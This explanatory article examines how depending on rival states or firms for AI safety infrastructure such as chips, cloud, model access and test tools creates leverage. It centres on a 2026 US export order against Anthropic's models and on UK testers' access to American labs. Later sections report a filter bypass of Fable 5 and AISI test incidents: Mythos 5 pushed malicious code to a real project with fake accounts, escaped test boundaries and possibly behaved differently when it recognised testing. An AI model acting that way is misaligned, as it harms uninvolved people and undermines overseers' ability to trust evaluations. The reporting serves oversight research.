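# Risks of relying on rival states or firms for AI safety infrastructure

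## What AI safety infrastructure is and how dependence on it becomes leverage

AI safety infrastructure is the hardware, software, model access and organisations outside an AI system that people use to test, monitor, secure or verify it. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid needs computers, test software, permission to query the model, and staff who can interpret the results. Few governments or AI companies have all of these themselves. The supplier of what they lack may be a hostile state, an ally with its own interests, or a competing firm. Any of the three can be a rival in the broad sense, but the risks differ a good deal between them.

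*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines infrastructure as systems and processes "external to an AI system" that help research and development on AI safety, such as computing resources and code packages. The paper ranks infrastructure among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, and treats evaluation and verification as separate areas. The cases below call for a wider definition that covers the equipment used in all three areas, for everyday checking as well as research. This includes a testing body's access to an unreleased model and the sensor that an inspector carries into a data centre.

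### The layers

Chips are the bottom layer of AI safety infrastructure. Tests of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) run on advanced processors. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes an estimated 92 percent of the most advanced ones. TSMC needs lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies almost all of them.

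The layer above chips is cloud capacity, the computing that organisations rent instead of owning. According to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, Canada has committed $2 billion to AI infrastructure under national control, but American cloud providers, which are subject to American law, still operate key facilities there.

Access to frontier models is a separate layer of AI safety infrastructure, because the developer decides who may examine a model before release. The American and British government AI safety institutes were able to jointly test OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 because OpenAI gave them access.

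AI safety infrastructure also includes evaluation tools. When an international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot testing exercise, it used Inspect, which the British institute had built, and Moonshot, from a foundation in Singapore, so most members were using software made by others.

Researchers can study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, on their own machines without asking permission again. Späth observes that openly released models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months, and regards this as the main reason advanced AI stays within reach of smaller states.

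The last layer is inspection equipment. An example from outside AI is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues describe safeguards that limit the aircraft to certified sensors of an agreed resolution and let the observed country inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. An AI counterpart might be a device that attests how much computing a data centre has used. Work on such devices is at an early stage.

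How much control a supplier keeps after delivery varies by layer. A cloud provider can close an account the same day. An installed chip keeps working unless someone has built in a way to stop it, and nobody can recall a file that a thousand people have downloaded. Späth concludes that no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer, so the others can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". This seems to overstate the two countries' independence, since by Späth's own account both rely on others for parts of the chip layer.

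### What a supplier can do

A supplier has five ways to use its position, and each one damages a different function of oversight.

- It can deny access, by revoking a licence, closing an account or refusing to ship. Testing suffers, because no examination takes place.
- It can degrade the supply, with an older model version, a slower service or a cap on queries. Measurement suffers. Evaluators often have to coax a model into showing its best performance (the bare instruction to "think step by step" once raised scores markedly), and a tester with too few attempts will underrate a dangerous ability.
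- It can watch. Confidentiality suffers, and independence with it: a developer that finds the test questions in its own logs can train its next model on them. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks may also expose what the tester knows about its own country's defences.
- It can tamper, for instance by inserting a backdoor, a hidden function that lets whoever placed it watch, alter or disable a system. Verification suffers. Bucknall and colleagues warn of "verification backdoors" with which a party to an agreement could feign compliance, and suggest developing such equipment in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.
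- It can attach conditions: no publication without consent, no questions on certain subjects, or a demand that has nothing to do with safety. Reporting and enforcement suffer. The tester may find the problem and be unable to tell anyone, or a regulator may soften a rule in order to keep its access.

Denial gets the most attention but is probably the easiest of the five to handle, because the victim knows about it. A tester without access has no result, whereas one with a secretly weakened model has a wrong result and may approve a release based on it. Watching can be mutual. Bucknall and colleagues note that on a shared computing cluster each side could more easily detect the other's progress towards dangerous capabilities, which might reassure both.

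### When dependence gives power

Bakers depend on flour, but no single miller can give them orders, because they can buy from others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the best-known recent account of how dependence becomes leverage, starts with the shape of networks. New participants tend to connect to whichever point already has the most connections. Each extra user makes that point more valuable to the others, and its operator learns more than anyone else. After some years, most traffic runs through a few hubs. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but they also give leverage to states with authority over them.

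Their main case is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system. European banks and the bank's American competitors worried about depending on a rival's system, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels. It carried its first message in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its allies could use it to follow an adversary's money or to shut that adversary out.

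Farrell and Newman distinguish the chokepoint effect, which is the power to limit or penalise others' use of a hub, from the panopticon effect, which is the power to collect the information that passes through it. Of the five actions, denial is an example of the chokepoint effect and watching is an example of the panopticon effect. Degrading the supply and attaching conditions are milder forms of the chokepoint effect. Tampering doesn't fit either effect very well, because it requires only one corrupted instrument and no hub.

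Both mechanisms require a network with few hubs and a state that has physical or legal jurisdiction over them, alone or with allies. This jurisdiction can extend abroad. For example, ASML's machines contain critical American parts, and Washington has used that fact to press the Netherlands not to license exports to China. The state also needs domestic laws and institutions that allow it to use the hubs. SWIFT and the internet differ on this condition. The United States could watch internet traffic without its allies' consent because so much of it passed through American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut out of the network. European privacy law limits what European governments can collect.

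Farrell and Newman describe their two case studies as a "plausibility probe". The cases show that the mechanisms exist but not how often states succeed with them, and both networks centre on the United States. The theory also fits AI safety infrastructure unevenly. Advanced chip fabrication clearly has a hub, but Inspect offers hardly any chokepoint because anyone may copy its code. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers and no shared network from their theory.

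Their theory concerns states, but many suppliers of AI safety infrastructure are companies. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term so that any "actor" with the right position in a network can exploit it, and neither of the two mechanisms requires that actor to be a state. Just Security gives the example of Elon Musk, who could influence the fighting in Ukraine by switching Starlink's satellite coverage on and off. A company may also have to act for its home government, so a customer abroad faces a risk from both, even if one of them is friendly.

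Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) made an older argument that does not depend on networks, which is that the side that can more easily do without an exchange has power over the other. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu recently tested Hirschman's predictions with a measure that gives more weight to goods that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reported their finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Leverage therefore depends on how much more one side would lose than the other if the exchange stopped, and economic size is a poor guide to it.

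### Why dependence may restrain both sides

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose *Power and Interdependence* founded the opposing tradition in the 1970s, recognized asymmetry and did early work on states that lack a substitute supplier. They were optimistic because they thought dependence seldom runs one way for long. A state that is strong in chips may be weak in minerals, so a rival it pressures over one can retaliate over the other. New hubs also develop alongside the old ones. Nye later applied this argument to cyberspace, where states with entangled economies have less reason to launch attacks that would also hurt themselves. Even successful leverage has a downside for the state using it. In their last joint article, in *Foreign Affairs*, Keohane and Nye argued that Donald Trump's fixation on hard power risks weakening the real sources of American strength.

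In AI safety, this argument has a further premise that doesn't apply to trade in steel or soya. If a badly tested system does damage across borders, the supplier that impeded the testing could be harmed too. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that a state might share a technique that keeps AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, simply because this lowers the risk for everyone. But the premise holds only to the extent that the supplier believes in the danger. A supplier that thinks the tests are a bureaucratic formality will see little risk in stopping them.

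Farrell and Newman answer that the big networks have become more centralised over time, contrary to Keohane and Nye's prediction. But Farrell and Newman limit this claim to the short to medium term and allow that networks may change in the longer run. The two pairs may therefore disagree mainly about how long alternatives take to appear.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that interdependence promotes peace or war depending on what states expect of future trade and whether they think it will benefit them or leave them vulnerable (summarized in Snyder, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, 2015). A dependent state that expects the exchange to continue has a reason to behave moderately, and so does a supplier that values its reputation. Once the dependent state expects a cut-off, its dependence gives it a reason to act early. Each side's precautions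 then alarm the other, in what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. The central example is Japan in 1941. Its government tried three rounds of diplomacy after the American oil embargo, and on Copeland's reading it moved definitively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent.

McAllister, Fordham and colleagues debated the book with Copeland in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). Benjamin Fordham criticized its evidence, which consists of 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991. Every period contains a crisis or ends in one, so the evidence omits pairs of states that stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after 1896. This omission weakens Copeland's claim to explain 86.7 percent of the cases. It is less of a problem for his claim that trade restrains states, because trade may have done so in the missing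 cases. Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, objected that nobody has measured leaders' expectations directly. Copeland agreed that no good measure exists and relies on archives instead.

Copeland also measures a state's dependence by how far its output would fall if trade stopped. Suppose its output is 100 without trade and 110 with it, but would fall to 85 if trade stopped because its economy has reorganised around imports. Its dependence is 25, the 10 it gained from trade plus the 15 it would lose in adjusting. If its partner's output rose to 107 with trade and would fall to 95 if trade stopped, the partner's dependence is 12, which gives the partner more leverage. Shea objected that a state can undo its specialisation and climb back to 100. Copeland replied that this helps little if it takes five years and the state's neighbours have meanwhile reached 115 or 130.

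### Replacement time

Shea's objection and Copeland's reply both depend on replacement time, the time a dependent party would need to get the same function from another source. Suppose a national testing body runs its evaluations on a foreign company's cloud, and moving elsewhere would take ten weeks. If the company cut off access, the body would lose 100 a week, in arbitrary units, and the company would lose 20 a week in income over those ten weeks.

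Testing body's loss: 10 × 100 = 1,000

Supplier's loss: 10 × 20 = 200

If the supplier carried out its threat, the body would lose 1,000 and the supplier would lose 200. The body is better off accepting any demand that costs it less than 1,000, and the supplier has no reason to make the threat over a demand worth less than 200. The supplier can therefore profitably extract concessions worth between 200 and 1,000.

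Suppose a replacement is ready in one week. The body's loss falls to 100, but the supplier still loses 200 from losing its customer, so no demand is both small enough for the body to accept and large enough to justify the threat. With these numbers, the threat is no longer worthwhile once the body can move within two weeks. This depends heavily on the supplier's loss running the full ten weeks. If the supplier could find another buyer after one week, it would lose only 20 and could still extract something worth between 20 and 100.

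How much a standby is worth depends on how likely the body thinks a cut-off is. A standby that cuts the replacement time from ten weeks to one saves the body 900 if a cut-off happens. It is therefore worth up to 90 if the chance of a cut-off is one in ten, and up to 450 if the chance is one in two. Each threat a supplier makes, even a successful one, makes a cut-off seem more likely and so raises the amount its customers can sensibly spend on reducing their dependence on it.

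The arithmetic treats all ten weeks alike, and in oversight they are not. If a developer releases a dangerous model in week three, a test in week eleven comes too late to stop it. Nor does the loss fall only on the testing body, since the people whom the model harms had no part in the bargain. Five questions therefore apply to every case:

1. Who depended on whom, and for what safety function?
2. What could the supplier do?
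3. What did it do?
4. How fast could the dependent party replace it?
5. What happened to oversight in the meantime?

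## The US order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, from letting any foreign national use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Two weeks later the government allowed selected American institutions to use one of them again, and the other returned worldwide on 1 July. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost tools they had only just obtained, and their governments had no part in the decision.

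### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked most cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test those safeguards before the launch.

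*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call on 11 June, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the problem.

Accounts of the next day conflict. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic told Politico that the government simply set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. The Anthropic side says that officials first asked for Dario Amodei, its chief executive, at about noon. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, so by that account the formal order came little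 more than five hours after first contact.

The letter required a licence for access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

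Anthropic probably shut the models off for everyone because of those last groups. An online service can estimate a user's location from their internet address, and Anthropic already bars access from China, but an address doesn't show the user's nationality. Many requests also come from software rather than from a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents. If an American retailer's help-desk software sends a thousand questions an hour under one company account, Anthropic can't tell which came from a Canadian employee. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build a check, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

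The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

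In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick is quoted announcing that a licence "is no longer required" for either model, at home or abroad. Anthropic's notice, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), confirms the July date and describes a new safety filter but no nationality checks. Corsummit's *Fable 5 restored* (2026) wrongly says that Fable returned on 18 June with nationality checks.

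### How export law reached a hosted model

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under rules administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives restricted source code to a visiting French colleague counts as exporting it to France. US permanent residents don't count as foreigners under these rules.

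BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, without first making a public rule. It has often sent these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, because it barred all foreigners worldwide from models that had not previously been under export controls.

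It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be controlling. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. These are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach only the company's foreign staff. The second is the model's answers. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That could justify blocking certain answers, but it's a poor basis for blocking foreign users from ordinary tasks such as working on a spreadsheet. The third is access to the running model, and the order seems to have relied on treating that access as an export.

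Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating access to the model as a deemed export stretches the rules considerably. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable user types a prompt and gets a reply, without seeing weights or source code. The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay notes that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access,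 which suggests that lawmakers also doubted that existing law covered it.

The letter's legal citations were also odd. One was to a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order also applied to civilians in countries outside that set, such as Britain. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

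The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. The legal doubts offer little protection to anyone who depends on such a model, because the order took effect within hours and a court would probably have needed weeks to rule. Farrell and Newman thought the United States lacked domestic institutions for cutting other states out of the internet. For hosted AI models, a private letter from BIS comes close to serving as one, at least until a court rejects it.

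### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its filters were meant to block. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

Officials had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to Politico. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable. Officials were also baffled that Amodei, who had compared the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, wouldn't take a model down to fix a known weakness. Politico's sources say he asked for more time and information and didn't commit to withdrawing the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

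Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow because it unlocked only one borderline behaviour. No tester had found a "universal jailbreak" in Fable, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviours. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said that no developer can prevent all narrow bypasses, so recalling models on this ground would halt new releases across the industry.

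This comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what a more patient attacker might have produced with the same trick, which is presumably what worried the officials. Anthropic was also an interested party. Its statement of 12 June said only that minor flaws had been found, and it first mentioned the exploit code in its notice of 30 June. However, Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testing body thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but a worldwide ban seems a disproportionate response to one.

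Anthropic did give the government a fix by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless coding requests. The order may have slowed this work. Rozenshtein warned at the time that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed for the fix. Anthropic's foreign employees were not allowed to use the models until 26 June.

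Anthropic has the better case on process. It says it received only verbal evidence before the order. It had not opposed government power over releases in principle, and days earlier Amodei had published an essay calling for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But the letter contained no evaluation that Anthropic could have answered.

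### What the allies lost

Foreign users of Fable 5 lost a general-purpose assistant that they had been able to use for three days. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been stripped of access. Most users could switch the same evening to an older Claude model or a competitor's, with some loss of quality and some work to adapt their software. Few are likely to have lost much help with cyber defence, because Fable 5 refused most security tasks.

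Mythos 5 was harder to replace. About 50 organisations were using it to find and repair vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, and Anthropic describes it as better at this than any other model. The order did not cover Anthropic's earlier models, so organisations that already had Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been giving to selected partners since April, should have kept it. By early June the US government had approved 111 trusted organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, so the fallback was not limited to Americans. The European Union, however, received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon and other US agencies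 were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, officials and executives said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban. They argued that it hampered the search for software flaws and that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rival systems. The second argument weakens the first, because if the advance was small, defenders could switch models with little loss. The complaint about lost defences is most convincing for Mythos 5, but the damage there depends on how much a few weeks' delay in repairing software matters, and nobody has published a figure for that.

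Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to Donald Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU reportedly lobbied as well. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would more likely be worldwide than country by country. Britain did not get an earlier date, despite its intelligence alliance with the US and their shared history of testing AI models. The US did relax the order worldwide for Fable. For Mythos 5, American institutions got access first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its partners abroad.

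Other politicians warned against dependence in general. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, says that others can unplug infrastructure that they control, and the Finnish MEP Aura Salla says that Europe cannot keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. The search for alternatives was already under way when the US issued the order, as the European Commission had presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June. But the order made a cut-off look more likely, which made a backup supplier more valuable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would be wrong not to diversify, but he did not blame Washington, saying "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation" (*Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, Bloomberg Government,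 2026).

### Coercion or a clumsy recall

Some Europeans described the order as a kill switch, meaning a legal order rather than a device hidden in the software. There is no sign that Washington demanded anything from Britain or the EU in return for access, as one would expect if it were using its allies' dependence as leverage. The order also hurt American customers and undercut an official programme to sell American AI systems to allies, as Axios pointed out in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Christakis concludes in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally.

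The choice of export law doesn't prove hostility to foreigners either. The US government had no licensing system for AI models and no statute for recalling one. It could use export law quickly, but that law distinguishes foreigners from Americans, so even an order issued purely for safety would fall on foreigners.

Foreign access was nonetheless a significant concern. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Other reports identify the company as SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications firm, which denied any such ties. Anthropic says it cut the company off promptly when asked. According to the *Washington Post*, the National Security Agency was pressing for controls even before Fable's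 release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who says suspicions about China were part of the motive, though Anthropic says officials did not raise them during the dispute over Fable. The government probably wanted to keep the models from China and accepted that acting quickly meant allies would lose access too.

The argument that the order was coercive is stronger if its target was Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. The government restored foreign access after Anthropic promised it earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended existing cooperation. Sacks denied any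 connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the quick settlement somewhat supports him, since a government intent on punishing the company could have held out longer.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that the order was not simply a vendetta against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a short list of government-approved partners, and Chatham House reports that the government had requested the limit. Unlike the Anthropic order, this limit did not take away a tool that people were already using, and officials apparently needed no formal order to impose it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary system of pre-release review that Trump had set up on 2 June. By July, then, BIS was using the order as a warning to other developers, whatever officials had intended on 12 June.

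A clumsy recall therefore fits what happened to the allies better than coercion does, although Washington knew by the weekend how the order was harming them and declined to make an exception. For a British hospital or a European regulator, the motive made no practical difference. The order also affected oversight unevenly. Its restrictions on foreigners covered safety institutes outside the United States, as Chatham House notes, even though Britain's had helped test Fable before its release. The settlement then gave American agencies more access to Anthropic's future models but promised nothing comparable to other countries' agencies.

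## British and European testers who depend on American labs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could help test Fable 5 only because Anthropic allowed it to. No British law entitles AISI to see an unreleased model. On 1 September Anthropic released a new Mythos model without showing it to AISI first, and later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October. The European Union can legally demand access, but its cybersecurity agency negotiated for months to get a model and received it only after Anthropic had released a newer one.

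### What a tester gets

The British government set up AISI in 2023, inside its science and technology department. AISI studies what advanced models can do and develops ways to reduce their risks. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg ranks AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. AISI wrote its own test software, Inspect, but has no frontier model of its own. Even Google DeepMind, the London lab with which it has a research agreement, belongs to an American company.

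Testers need more than an ordinary customer's account for this work, because the public version of a frontier model refuses much of what a hacker would ask, and testing it partly measures its filters. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested versions with the cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore show what the models can do if an attacker gets round the filters, but are little guide to what the public can do with them.

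The developer also decides how long a tester has and what else it learns. METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has published some of the terms on which it tested Mythos 5.1, the model that AISI did not get (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days with the model and could read its written reasoning as it worked. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for interview. METR worked unpaid and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off the final text. AISI's terms may well differ, but METR's show that even a cooperative developer controls many details, including the wording of the published result.

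### What the tests found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

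The other exercise, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network was small and poorly secured, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

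AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it neared that limit, so a lower limit would have made it look weaker.

Testers who see only an early version of a model may also underrate what the developer eventually releases. A month later, AISI tested a newer Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each time, luck could explain much of the difference between the versions. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

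By the end of the year AISI had needed to build much harder tests. It consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and designed Zero Energy as a company network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

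GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The same article notes that the safeguards were off, the simulation had no security team, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

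OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in late June and GPT-6 Astra in early September. In little more than two months, its models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it every time. A testing body that lost access for a single release could miss a change of that size.

AISI has also found behaviour it was not asked to look for. During its hacking tests in July 2026, models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. AISI was partly at fault, because a test environment should keep models away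 from outsiders however they behave. It has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

AISI's researchers then re-created the test in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

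Anthropic ran its own analysis and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had recognised that they were in a test. The first explanation would suit any developer, so a second opinion from a body that doesn't sell models is useful.

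These disclosures probably affected Anthropic's judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. AISI's incident was presumably among them, though Anthropic was also investigating cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly closed tests.

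### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1 before its release but AISI had not. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American labs were turning protectionist to align with the Trump administration.

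AISI's only substitute, a poor one, was to use Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer once the model was public. It could have measured how well the model finds vulnerabilities in source code, since all users are allowed to search for them, but the filters block many of the other tasks in AISI's tests. Any results would also have come after the release.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it excluded AISI, but the American government's wishes are a likelier reason than punishment for the embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 that AISI had published only a month before. In its launch announcement, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. OpenAI's models had also misbehaved in the July tests, yet OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before releasing it at about the same time as Mythos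 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the rule applied "because they're American companies" and because it had been US policy for every new frontier model.

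Earlier in the year, AISI had worked on Fable 5 before its June launch and on GPT-6 Astra before its September launch. That is hard to reconcile with the second reason, unless American testers had finished first both times.

The requested delay could still have amounted to an exclusion. Suppose a developer opens a model to outside testers 20 working days before launch. If the American review takes 15 of those days, AISI has five left, half of what METR had for Mythos 5.1. If the review takes all 20, AISI gets the model the same day as customers. Developers in a race have little reason to postpone a release for a foreign tester, so the request could have had this effect without mentioning the launch date.

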